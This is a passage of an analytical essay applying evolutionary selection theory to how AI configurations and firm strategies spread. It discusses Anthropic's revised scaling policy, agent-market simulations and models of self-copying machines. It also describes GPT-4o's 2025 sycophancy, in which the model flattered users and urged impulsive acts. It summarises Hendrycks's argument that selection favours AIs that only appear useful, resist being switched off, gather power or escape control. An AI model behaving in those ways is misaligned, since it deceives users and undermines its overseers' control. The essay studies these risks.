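They don't estimate how much of a routine survives each copy, and the amount matters a great deal. If each imitator keeps nine tenths of the routine's steps, 73 percent of the original steps remain after three successive copies, and it makes sense to speak of one strategy spreading through an industry. If each keeps half, about 12 percent remain, and the third imitator has mostly invented its own strategy.

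### Copying or replacement

The two counts are most useful together, because copying and replacement can have the same effect on strategies but opposite effects on owners. Suppose the two original delegators want only profit, while the other eight owners use their computing power to run services for their home towns. In one version of the year, four of the eight copy delegation, as before. In the other, nobody copies, but each delegator buys out two of the other owners and applies its own strategy and aims to what it bought.

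| | Four owners copy | Delegators take over four owners |
|---|---|---|
| Share under delegation at end | 60% | 60% |
| Selection, counting owners | 0 | +40 points |
| Transmission, counting owners | +40 points | 0 |
| Selection, counting strategies | +40 points | +40 points |
| Owners remaining | 10 | 6 |
| Share serving the towns at end | 80% | 40% |

The two years look the same if we count only strategies. But after the year of copying, all ten owners still control a tenth of the computing power each, and the imitators' obedient AIs still serve the towns. After the year of takeovers, four owners and their aims are gone. Those aims are lost whether or not serving a town slows an owner's growth.

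Copying a strategy sometimes changes people's aims. An owner might copy a rival's scheme of paying managers bonuses for growth, and find after a few years that its own managers no longer care much about the town. Even then, the owner remains and can abolish the scheme.

Going back may be difficult, though, because routines decay if nobody uses them, as Hodgson and Knudsen point out. An owner that delegates everything for five years may find that its reviewers have left and that nobody remembers what they checked. Going back is even harder after a takeover, because the owner who might have wanted to do so no longer controls the firm.

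The difference also affects what a government can do. A limit on takeovers would have prevented the loss of the four owners but would not have stopped delegation from spreading by copying. Requiring people to review a minimum share of decisions would have slowed delegation in both cases but would not have protected the owners from takeover.

Whether to count owners or strategies therefore depends on the question. We should count owners to find out who will control resources and for what purposes. We can count strategies to find out how much human review will remain, as long as we also check whether they spread by copying or by growth. In the ten-owner example, imitation would account for all of what Andersen calls the innovation effect, so it would help to report imitation separately.

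### Anthropic's change of policy in 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a real case in which a strategy changed and its owner did not. It published a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable.

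This promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready had an exception, though many people understood it as unconditional. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points to a footnote that would have let the company lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. In Williams and Freund's view, the promise had always been conditional in principle, but Anthropic had failed to correct the impression that it was binding.

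The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the promise. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead, or if every relevant competitor had strong safeguards that Anthropic could not yet match. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place.

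If we count owners, this is entirely a transmission effect, because Anthropic replaced its policy from one day to the next and no company had to fail for the old one to disappear. If we count strategies, one fewer company promises to pause. Anthropic has kept changing the policy since then. The changelog in the July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions, four of them later than the February revision.

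In its policy, Anthropic gives a collective action problem as a reason for the new approach: if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive also cited competitors' progress as part of the reasoning. But the policy adds that this situation had not yet arisen, so the company was acting on a loss it expected. An owner can therefore change strategy in anticipation of selection, before any difference in growth has appeared.

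In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave as reasons that its capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than expected, that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for it for about a year and saw it primarily as a way to correct design flaws. One such flaw, according to Williams and Freund, was that the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

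These are mostly explanations from the people who made the change, who had reason to present it favourably. Still, the new conditions for delay refer directly to what competitors do, so competition clearly influenced the design. We can't tell how much of the change competition explains, because we can't observe what Anthropic would have done without rivals.

Earlier, the policy spread by copying. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first announcement. Williams and Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic that have done so since 2023. If we count companies rather than resources, this type of policy went from one company to 12 in about two and a half years, a fitness of 12, and it didn't need to displace any company to spread.

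It is less clear who copied whom. Williams and Freund say that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. But Karnofsky recalls working in 2023 with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to develop and pitch the idea. Some companies may have taken it from METR rather than from Anthropic, in which case their frameworks and Anthropic's policy share a source. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks, which adds the kind of outside source that Hodgson and Knudsen describe.

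A published policy is also much easier to copy than the routines behind it. Anthropic wanted its models to resist users seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky explains that this required filters in the company's production systems, decisions about which customers to exempt, and agreements with the partners who offer its models on other platforms. The work involved departments with different managers and priorities. A rival could copy the document in a week without acquiring any of this. Nobody ever tested whether Anthropic had a working routine for pausing, and Williams and Freund thought it unlikely that the company would have paused.

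Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could introduce it at a cost similar to or lower than the competitor's. Anthropic does not necessarily promise to delay a model in the meantime. Under this rule, a safeguard's chance of spreading to Anthropic depends on how well it works and what it costs to adopt, not on whether the company that invented it is growing.

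Other companies may now copy the revision. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but added regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of safety goals. Williams and Freund hope competitors will adopt these additions, but worry that some will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything.

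## Can AI configurations be selected while every AI obeys?

An AI configuration can spread even if no AI wants to spread, because obedient AIs still differ in speed, cost and caution, and owners tend to keep and copy the profitable configurations. Owners can also copy a configuration more exactly than they can copy a company's routines.

Suppose a travel agency tries two configurations for rebooking passengers after cancelled flights. One takes ten seconds and costs 4 cents per passenger. The other checks each passenger's visa first, takes two minutes and costs 30 cents. Both do what the agency asked. If the agency keeps the cheaper configuration and runs 50 more copies of it, both cheap rebooking and rebooking without a visa check become more common.

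### How models read vague instructions

Instructions also leave gaps that a model has to fill. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared how Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini fill them. They asked each model to write strategies for games in which players gain by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. In some prompts they asked for a collective strategy, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and in others for a selfish one.

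In one game, each player can keep a unit of money or put it in a pot, which is doubled and split equally among the players. The researchers ran every strategy against all possible sequences of the other players' moves in a short four-player version. Under the collective prompts, Claude's strategies contributed 68 percent of the time, GPT's 67 percent and Gemini's 39 percent. Gemini's strategies were closest to contributing only if all three other players had just done so, while the other models' were closer to contributing if at least one had. Both rules are reasonable ways to be "prosocial".

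Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could copy one another's model and prompt. Each user compared earnings with another user chosen at random and was more likely to copy them if they had earned more. The pressure to copy higher earners was mild, because even the largest possible gap in earnings raised the chance of copying only from 50 to 73 percent. After 2,000 generations of the pot game, 89 percent of users had the selfish prompt when they played in groups of 64, and total earnings were only 4 percent of the way from the worst possible result to the best. In groups of four, 60 percent had the selfish prompt, and total earnings were 65 percent of the way to the best result.

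Group size matters partly because a player who contributes a dollar gets back 50 cents in a group of four but only 3 cents in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues suspect that group selection also contributes, because small groups more often consist entirely of collective strategies, and such groups earn far more than others.

Selection also favoured the harsher of two interpretations of the selfish prompt, although every AI followed its prompt. In the groups of 64, GPT with the selfish prompt ended with 65 percent of users, while Gemini with the same prompt had 16 percent. Gemini's selfish strategies had contributed much more often than GPT's in every round except the last. Groups made up only of Gemini's selfish strategies still did well, while groups of GPT's came close to the worst possible result.

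All 512 users remained throughout the simulation, so selection acted on configurations, not users. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, and Willis and colleagues present it as an indication of risks rather than a forecast.

### Hendrycks's argument that selection favours selfish AIs

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expected competition to do more than spread harsh interpretations. He argued that the most influential AIs would probably become selfish and that people could lose control to them. The argument has five premises:

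- **AIs meet Lewontin's conditions.** There will be many different AIs, because a bank and an army need different ones. New versions will resemble old ones, and some will spread faster than others.
- **Competition erodes safety.** Companies hand over more decisions and loosen their rules to keep up with rivals. In Hendrycks's example, a company tells its AI not to get caught breaking the law instead of telling it not to break the law, and the AI does better because it has more options.
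- **Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.** AIs that merely appear useful, that are hard to switch off or that gather power will spread faster than others.
- **The usual sources of cooperation won't protect people.** AIs have reason to return favours only while people can still benefit them. Selection for helping relatives would favour other AIs, and groups of AIs would do better without human members.
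- **AIs will become more intelligent than people.** Selfish AIs could then resist attempts to control them.

By selfishness, Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads an AI's information at the expense of others, with or without a selfish motive. He counts an AI that takes over people's jobs, even if it has no concept of a person. An obedient AI could be selfish in this sense just by doing its work well.

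### Domestication and blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Those conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. In the wild, nobody chooses which animals breed, and selection often favours animals that take what they can. But when people domesticated dogs, breeders of many kinds wanted meek and obedient animals, and they killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Domestication also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it produced nearly the opposite of selfishness.

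Boudry and Friederich think AI development is closer to domestication, because people decide which systems to copy, release and retire. Market competition alone doesn't change this. Airlines have competed for decades, and flying has become safer because passengers and regulators care about crashes.

Domesticated AIs can still be dangerous, though. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AIs selfish and dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision.

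Hendrycks argued that because people under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, their choices are better understood as natural selection than as artificial selection. The pressure does limit what people can choose. But a company under pressure to cut costs will look for an AI that cuts costs, and it has no reason to want one that resists being switched off. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the traits buyers want bring other traits with them.

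### Selecting for one trait and getting another

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that produced such a side effect. Each population had 20 agents, which all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent was given the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose instructions were reworded from those of one of the five most profitable survivors.

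In one market, each wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. An average agent at the start would have lost a little over 200 units a round in either market and gone bankrupt in about five rounds. In a third condition, the researchers removed two agents at random each round, so there was no selection. They ran each condition ten times.

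| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, although the market neither rewarded nor penalized it. The model calculates better when it writes out its working, so agents that wrote less made more mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token count was 0.82. By the end, the instructions in this market included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". Neither the agents nor the model that reworded their instructions had information about what the market rewarded. The agents could follow their instructions exactly while the population became nearly useless at arithmetic.

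Accuracy also rose without selection, from 38 to 67 percent. With only ten runs, that rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewording tends to add encouragement to work carefully. In the Price equation, this bias belongs in the transmission term. The 57-point rise in the first market therefore overstates the effect of selection there. In the second market, selection probably had to overcome the bias.

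A customer who checked the answers would soon stop paying an agent that was wrong nine times out of ten. The second market resembles real markets only where buyers can't or don't check the work, as may happen with long reports or personal advice.

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025 with GPT-4o, a model in its commercial product ChatGPT. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

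Before the launch, OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the users' response. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

In this case, OpenAI used user approval to help train the model and to help decide which version to give everyone. Only the choice of version is selection among configurations. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It compares training to the development of one organism and treats whole trained models and their lineages as what selection acts on.

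Hendrycks had warned in 2023 that AIs might spread by telling users what they wanted to hear. But people noticed the flattery and removed it within days, which looks more like domestication than blind selection. The model was also not clearly obeying, since OpenAI's guidelines for it discourage sycophancy. Still, the case shows that a developer can select a trait it doesn't want when its tests measure something else.

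### Which premises survive if every AI obeys?

Obedient AIs still meet Lewontin's conditions. Competition can also still erode safety, but only through owners loosening their rules and AIs faithfully following the looser ones.

The premise about selfishness holds only in part. Obedient AIs would not deceive their owners, resist being switched off or gather power for themselves. But a configuration could spread at people's expense if its owner profited from that or failed to notice.

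If every AI obeys its owner, whether AIs have their own reasons to cooperate with people matters much less, because they act on their owners' reasons instead. An AI's superior intelligence doesn't threaten its owner's control over it, but it could give the owner more power over everyone else.

Assuming obedience leaves open whether obedience would last. If a slightly disobedient AI spread faster than obedient ones, the assumption would gradually become false.

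### Ely and Szentes's model of self-copying machines

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, study this possibility in an economy of profit-maximising firms. Firms use hardware, H, and electricity, E, to produce an output, F(H, E), which can become either new hardware or consumer goods. Hardware lasts for one period, so a steady economy has to replace all of it and can consume what is left:

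C = F(H, E) − H

Each firm has one machine and decides how much electricity, e, to give it. The machine produces f(e) units of output. Its AI turns the first h units into new machines, copies its own software onto them, and turns the remaining units into consumer goods. The efficient value of h is 1, because each machine then replaces itself exactly once.

Suppose a machine normally produces 3 units, and an efficient one makes 1 new machine and 2 units of consumer goods. In a few machines, a copying error raises h, the number of new machines each one makes, to 1.1, which leaves 1.9 units of consumer goods. If these machines get as much electricity as the others, their number grows by 10 percent a generation. Starting from one machine in 1,000, they would make up more than a tenth of all machines after 50 generations.

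Prices can prevent this if buyers know exactly what software each machine has. Suppose consumer goods sell for 1 per unit, the electricity for a normal run costs 2, and nobody will pay for machines with h above 1. A firm with an efficient machine earns 2 from consumer goods, which covers the electricity, and sells the new machine for what it paid for the old one. A firm with a faulty machine earns only 1.9 and can't sell the copies, so it loses 0.1 by running the machine and does better to unplug it. Even if buyers know which machines are faulty, firms would have no reason to unplug them if they sold for the same price as efficient ones.

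If buyers can't tell the machines apart, all machines have the same price and get the same electricity, and the faulty ones spread. The only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make only more machines and people consume nothing.

When buyers see a noisy signal of how many copies a machine makes, the only stable outcome is still zero consumption, even if the signal is almost perfect. A machine with h = 1.01 has a tenth of the growth advantage of one with h = 1.1. But its signals look so much like an efficient machine's that prices affect it far less than a tenth as much as they affect the h = 1.1 machine, so some faults are always small enough to spread.

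Very small faults also spread very slowly. With h = 1.001, the number of faulty machines would take almost 700 generations to double. Firms in the model can never correct the software, but a real company probably could long before then. The model shows which outcomes are stable if nobody intervenes, but not how soon an economy would reach them.

The machines in the model are not fully obedient. A firm can unplug its machine, but it can't choose how the machine divides its output or what software goes onto new machines. With fully obedient AI, the firm would make both choices. Ely and Szentes start from an economy in which firms choose how to divide output, and its only equilibrium is efficient. But a tiny departure from obedience is enough to change that result, and a vague instruction might cause one. An AI told to build "enough" spare machines could interpret "enough" a little generously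 and pass that interpretation on to every copy.

### When rival firms rent the same model

So far, a configuration has spread when its users prospered or others copied it, but shared models complicate this. Suppose two accounting firms of equal size, Kemble and Lorne, have each built their own AI. Kemble's refers 30 percent of tax returns to a person, and Lorne's refers 10 percent. Kemble grows by a factor of 1.1 and Lorne by 1.3. Taking these growth factors as fitness, the covariance between fitness and referral rate is −1 and mean fitness is 1.2, so selection lowers the average referral rate by 1/1.2, or about 0.83 percentage points.

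Now suppose both firms rent the same model with the same settings, and it refers 20 percent of returns. Lorne may still grow faster, perhaps because it has better offices, but the selection term for referrals is zero because the two firms no longer differ in that trait. Then the developer releases an update that cuts the referral rate to 12 percent. The average falls by 8 percentage points, almost ten times as much as in the year of selection, and all of that fall is in the transmission term.

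A shared model can also do equally well whichever of its users wins. Suppose Kemble and Lorne rent the same model and together have 70 percent of a market, while a third firm, Moss, rents a different model and has the other 30 percent. If either Kemble or Lorne takes half of the other's customers, their model still serves 70 percent of the market. If Moss then switches to that model, the model's share rises to 100 percent without Moss losing any customers.

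One configuration can reach a very large number of users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and said that a single default personality could not suit them all.

Giving agents the same model removes only the differences between them that come from the model. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents all used the same model, but differences in their instructions were enough for accuracy to rise in one market and collapse in the other.

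The choice of model can also determine the outcome of selection among strategies. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents played a game about giving and the higher-scoring half of each generation advised the next. Cooperation increased among agents that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those that ran on GPT-4o. The experiment had no control group without selection, so some of the difference may have come from how the models wrote new strategies.

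Firms that rent different models may also end up with similar ones. Boudry and Friederich point out that technology companies constantly borrow features from their competitors, which mixes the lines of descent and makes natural selection a less useful description. *Task Ecologies* gives the example of training on human feedback, which spread from one AI developer to another. A fault in a widely shared model or method would affect most firms at once, leaving few unaffected rivals to grow in their place.

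## When does a firm, a coalition or a nation count as a unit of selection?

Competition between firms can't remove a fault that they all share, and the same is true of competition between alliances or nations. With groups, though, we first have to define what success means.

### Larger groups and more groups

A group can succeed because its members grow or because it produces new groups. The biologists John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler called these processes multilevel selection 1 and multilevel selection 2. In the first, a group's fitness is the average fitness of its members. In the second, it is the number of groups that descend from it.

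Two architects' practices, Oakley and Pell, each start with 100 AI-run units. Over ten years, Oakley expands to 300 units. Pell stays at 100, but four of its managers leave, and each starts a 25-unit practice that works the way Pell does.

| | Oakley | Pell and its spin-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Units at start | 100 | 100 |
| Units at end | 300 | 200 |
| Fitness, counting units | 3 | 2 |
| Practices at end | 1 | 5 |
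| Fitness, counting practices | 1 | 5 |

Suppose Oakley's head office approves every design, while the units at Pell and its spin-offs approve their own. The share of units under central approval rises from 50 to 60 percent, but the share of practices that use it falls from 50 to 17 percent. Counting units shows how most designs get approved, while counting practices shows how a typical practice is organised.

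The insurers Ingram and Jessop were an example of multilevel selection 1, because Ingram grew by a factor of 1.64 without founding another insurer. A study of who controls resources will mostly need this version. Multilevel selection 2 also requires new groups to resemble the groups they came from, as offspring resemble their parents.

### Firms, alliances and nations

Firms fit multilevel selection 1 well, since a firm's units share its credit, reputation and payroll. They only sometimes fit multilevel selection 2, because people who leave to start their own company take habits and perhaps a few colleagues with them, but seldom a whole organisation. If Pell's managers could take a complete AI configuration, the practices they started would resemble Pell much more closely.

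An alliance of companies is a weaker candidate for a unit of selection. Its members keep their own money and owners, and one can prosper while another shrinks. The data-sharing alliance between Corran and Dunmore gained market share, but if quick answers would have won the same customers without the shared data, the alliance was no more a unit of selection than the set of brokers with green logos. Alliances also hardly ever produce new alliances. If companies in another industry copied an alliance's charter, the charter would be spreading as a strategy does.

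Nations can grow, and their governments link the fortunes of the people and firms inside them through taxes, courts and armies. New nations appear when regions secede, and governments copy one another's constitutions. But only about 200 nations exist, and few new ones appear in a decade, so multilevel selection 2 among nations must be slow and depend heavily on luck.

Conquest is harder to classify. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (Smith, 2020) discusses the Nuer and the Dinka, two peoples of what is now South Sudan. The Nuer were better organised for war and expanded at the Dinka's expense. They killed some Dinka, but many others joined the Nuer. Similarly, in a company takeover, the target disappears as a firm while most of its staff and machines keep working under the buyer's rules.

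### Conditions that strengthen selection between groups

Selection between groups is strongest when groups differ from one another, members of the same group are alike, little passes between groups, and some groups grow much faster than others or replace them. Rules that stop members of a group from gaining at one another's expense also strengthen it. We can only infer how obedient AI would affect these conditions, based on how it differs from human staff.

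Members of a firm would probably become more alike, because every part of the firm can be given the same AI configuration. The firm will also behave more like a single competitor if all the AIs obey the chief executive. But if each division head has an obedient AI, those AIs will help the division heads fight over budgets, and competition inside the firm could become fiercer.

Differences between firms would shrink if most firms rented the same model, and last longer if firms kept their own configurations secret.

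A modest amount of mixing can reverse the outcome. Ingram's units were 80 percent cautious and Jessop's 20 percent, and caution spread. If the insurers had first exchanged a tenth of their units, the shares would have been 74 and 26 percent, and caution would still have spread, but barely. If they had exchanged a fifth, the shares would have been 68 and 32 percent, and caution would have declined.

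Moving AI between firms might mix their practices less than moving people does, because employees bring habits from their old jobs, while a rented model need not bring anything from its last customer. A stolen configuration would mix practices more, as would an update that a developer sends to all its customers.

Obedient AI could also let firms outgrow one another faster. A broker that has to hire and train people may need years to double in size, but one that needs only computing power might do it in months. But a favoured unit inside a firm could double just as fast, so the balance between selection among firms and selection within them might not change.

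Biologists use the term "policing" for the suppression of competition within a group. Honeybee workers, for example, eat most of the eggs that other workers lay, so a worker gains little by laying her own. Elinor Ostrom's rules for communities that share a resource, which Harré applied to companies, have a similar effect. Enforcement takes effort, and people may leave it to others. Smith reports that many such communities solve this problem by letting those who catch offenders keep the fines.

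An obedient AI could make policing much easier by reading every transaction in a company, but it could also help a manager hide transactions if the manager told it to. The company would therefore need control of the records as well as a good monitor.

### When helping the group also pays the helper

Smith separates two kinds of altruism. In both, a helper grows more slowly than the other members of its group. In strong altruism, the helper also grows more slowly than it would have if it hadn't helped, while in weak altruism it grows faster, because it gets back enough of the benefit.

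The insurers' growth rule, 1 + p − 0.2z, can produce either kind. In a firm with 100 units, a unit that becomes cautious raises the firm's cautious share, p, by 0.01. It gains 0.01 from the better customer file and loses 0.2 from the extra checking. In a firm with four units, the same decision raises p by 0.25, so the unit gains 0.05 overall and the other three units gain 0.25 each.

Weak altruism can spread even if groups form at random, whereas strong altruism needs altruists to cluster together. This is some reason to expect restraint to be easier among a few large AI developers than among thousands of small firms. A developer with a quarter of the market would receive a large part of any gain in public trust from its caution, though its less cautious rivals would still gain more.

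### How quickly one group replaces another

The theory of cultural group selection applies these ideas to human societies. According to the theory, customs differ between groups and persist within them, and groups whose customs help them cooperate tend to displace or absorb the rest.

In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used the rates at which groups in New Guinea had died out to test whether cultural group selection could happen fast enough to matter. According to Smith, they estimated that a custom would probably need more than 500 years to spread through conflict between groups.

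A simple calculation shows why selection among groups takes so long. Suppose that in each generation of 25 years, 10 percent of the groups without a useful custom disappear, and the remaining groups fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. A custom that starts in one group out of 100 then needs about 65 generations, or 1,600 years, to reach 90 percent of groups. If 30 percent disappear in each generation, it needs about 19 generations, or a little under 500 years.

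Firms fail much more often than tribes. If 10 percent of the firms without some practice closed every year, the practice would need about 65 years to spread as far. That is much faster than in New Guinea, but AI developers replace their models within months, so practices involving a particular model would not have time to become common through the failure of firms that lack them. They could spread fast enough if other firms copied them, or if the firms already using them grew faster.

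### Cultural and genetic differences

Groups must also differ enough for selection to act on them. People move and marry between neighbouring groups, which keeps the groups genetically similar. Customs can still differ between groups if newcomers adopt local ways.

Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope*, compared cultural and genetic differences between neighbouring societies using F_ST, the share of all variation that lies between groups rather than within them. F_ST is zero if every group has the same mix and one if each group is uniform and different from the others. For Ingram and Jessop it is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, and caution needed an F_ST above 0.2 to spread. Bell and colleagues concluded that selection on large groups is more plausible for cultural variation than for genetic variation.

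That removes one obstacle to cultural group selection, but it doesn't show that selection took place. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, looked for evidence of it in Kenya. They studied 759 people from nine clans in four herding peoples, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, and recorded their beliefs about right conduct and their willingness to cooperate with people from other groups. Groups that were more culturally similar cooperated more with each other.

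Handley and Mathew had predicted this pattern, reasoning that if selection acts on cultural groups, norms of cooperation should extend to people who share the culture. But similar groups may also find it easier to understand and predict each other, which could produce the same pattern even if no group had ever displaced another.

### Competition between firms and trust among workers

Firms offer a more direct test, because researchers can compare workers who face different amounts of competition. The economists Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele made this comparison in four ways in *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality*, a preprint of their 2018 paper. They measured willingness to cooperate by asking whether most people can be trusted.

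The first comparison covered 614 American workers surveyed in 2004. Workers in more competitive industries were more trusting. On the fitted line, trust was about 19 percentage points higher in an industry where the 50 largest firms made almost none of the sales than in one where they made all of them.

The second comparison used changes in American banking law. From the 1970s, states began to admit banks from other states, in different years. Credit became easier to get, and more firms opened and closed. Trust barely changed for three years after a state's reform, then began to rise. After the reform, the share of trusting people rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points a year.

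The third followed 6,447 German workers between 2003 and 2013. Workers tended to become more trusting when they moved to a more competitive industry and less trusting when they moved to a less competitive one. The trust of those who stayed in the same industry changed very little on average. Earlier increases in trust did not predict a move to a more competitive industry, which counts against the idea that trusting people seek out competition.

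Francois and colleagues ran an experiment in Paris. In each of 19 rounds, a participant received 10 euros and could put some of it in a pot shared with an anonymous partner. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and split it equally, so participants got back only 75 cents for each euro they put in. Partners changed every round. For about half the participants, a pair received its pot only if it had put in at least as much as a rival pair.

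The median contribution fell from around 2 euros to well below 1 without the rival pair, but with it the median rose quickly and stayed above 6 euros until the last round. Afterwards, 67 percent of those who had faced competition said people can be trusted, compared with 51 percent of the others.

Seeing a rival contribute generously raised trust as much as seeing a partner do so, even though only the partner's generosity earned the participant money. Francois and colleagues infer that participants had learned something about how people behave, and were not just pleased with their winnings.

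These results support a link between competition among groups and cooperation inside them, but they aren't direct evidence of selection. No pair in the experiment died out or multiplied. The extra rule also changed participants' incentives, because anyone who expected everyone else to contribute 10 euros would lose the whole pot by contributing less. In the German data, individuals changed their minds after changing jobs. Both effects belong in the transmission term of the Price equation for people.

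The findings may not carry over to firms that run mostly on AI. Obedient AIs cooperate when their owners tell them to, whatever they have seen other AIs do. So cooperation within such a firm could improve without anyone in it becoming more trusting.

### Did groups select their customs, or did people design them?

The main objection to cultural group selection is that people can improve their own rules without waiting for a better-organised group to replace them. Smith cites Ostrom's account of Alanya, a Turkish fishing village that was exhausting its fish stocks in the 1970s. Without copying a more successful village or competing with one, the villagers settled on a system of fishing rights after about ten years of trial and error that benefited everyone and made cheating easy to detect.

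Smith also doubts the psychology in many versions of the theory. Some versions rely on people imitating the majority even when doing so leaves them worse off. But in experiments, people tend to copy whoever earns the most, which often makes them less cooperative. Other versions rely on people punishing norm-breakers simply for breaking the norm. Smith reports experiments in which people punished mainly when it was likely to make others treat them better later.

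A further doubt comes from a survey of 60 cultures, which found that much the same things counted as good in all of them, such as helping relatives, returning favours and being brave. If punishment can stabilise any custom, societies should have settled on many different customs, including useless and harmful ones. A defender could answer that groups with worse norms have already disappeared, a possibility Smith acknowledges.

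Robert Boyd, one of the theory's founders, gives a broader reply, in which people follow norms out of self-interest because others punish them if they don't. Selection between groups then determines which of the many stable arrangements becomes common. This version doesn't require self-sacrifice, so showing that cooperation benefits those who cooperate doesn't count against it. It does require arrangements to stay stable long enough for groups to outcompete one another, whereas Alanya changed its own in a decade.

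Groups can also spread their customs by being copied or by attracting migrants, which is faster than conquest. In California, water users devised rules for an underground basin without pressure from rival groups, and neighbouring districts later borrowed and adapted them. The rules had high fitness if we count customs, but no district had to grow or fail for them to spread. Smith concludes that the evidence supports competition between cultural groups in general, but offers little support for the special psychology that some versions of the theory require.

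Deliberate design is a stronger objection for owners of AI, because a board can rewrite the instructions of every AI in the company in an afternoon. Rules that serve the whole company are therefore weak evidence that selection between companies produced them.

### Would a loyal AI for each person be enough?

Organisations would not necessarily matter less if everybody had an AI that faithfully served their interests. Anyone who can build loyal AIs for individuals can also build them for corporations and states, which can afford more computing power.

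Suppose individuals acting for themselves have 60 percent of the influence over the world, corporations have 20 percent, and states have 20 percent. If AI doubles what individuals can do and quadruples what corporations and states can do, the individuals' share falls to 43 percent, even though every person can do more than before.

There are reasons to expect organisations to gain more from AI than individuals do. A company today loses information whenever one employee fails to tell another something. AIs that share everything they know would remove much of this handicap, which a person acting alone never had. A person who sues a large company today also faces human lawyers, who sometimes miss things. If both sides used AI, the person's cheap AI would be less likely to catch mistakes made by a company AI with vastly more computing power.

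But loyal AIs might also help individuals act together. Ten thousand tenants rarely negotiate with a landlord as a group, because it takes too much time, but their AIs could do it in minutes. This would reduce one of the main advantages of organisations, at least where the tenants want similar things.

A government could go further by giving every citizen an equally powerful AI and having these AIs debate and vote in an enormous parliament. It would also have to stop rich people and companies from using stronger AIs outside the parliament. This solution depends on the state protecting its citizens' influence, which loyal AIs alone would not guarantee.

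People might also live well with a small share of influence, as many pets do. People would then depend on organisations continuing to want them to live well.

The percentages don't show who controls the organisations. A pension fund's growth isn't a loss for its members if they can still decide what it does, and a state's growth need not be a loss for voters who can replace its government. The danger is greatest when an organisation grows because it no longer answers to the people it is supposed to serve.

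### When firms automate more than suits them

Firms can also harm the group they belong to without any selection. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry in which workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the savings, but the worker then spends less, and all firms in the industry share the lost sales.

Suppose seven identical firms pay 100 dollars a day for each job, and AI can do the job for 30 dollars, which saves 70. A worker who loses a job recovers 30 percent of the income elsewhere and would have spent half of the remaining 70 dollars on the industry's products, so the industry loses 35 dollars of sales. The firm that replaced the worker bears only a seventh of that loss, or 5 dollars.

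Some jobs are harder to automate than others, so the cost of fitting AI into the firm rises as it automates more. For a firm that automates a fraction αᵢ of its jobs, the change in daily profit per job is:

sαᵢ − ℓᾱ − kαᵢ²/2

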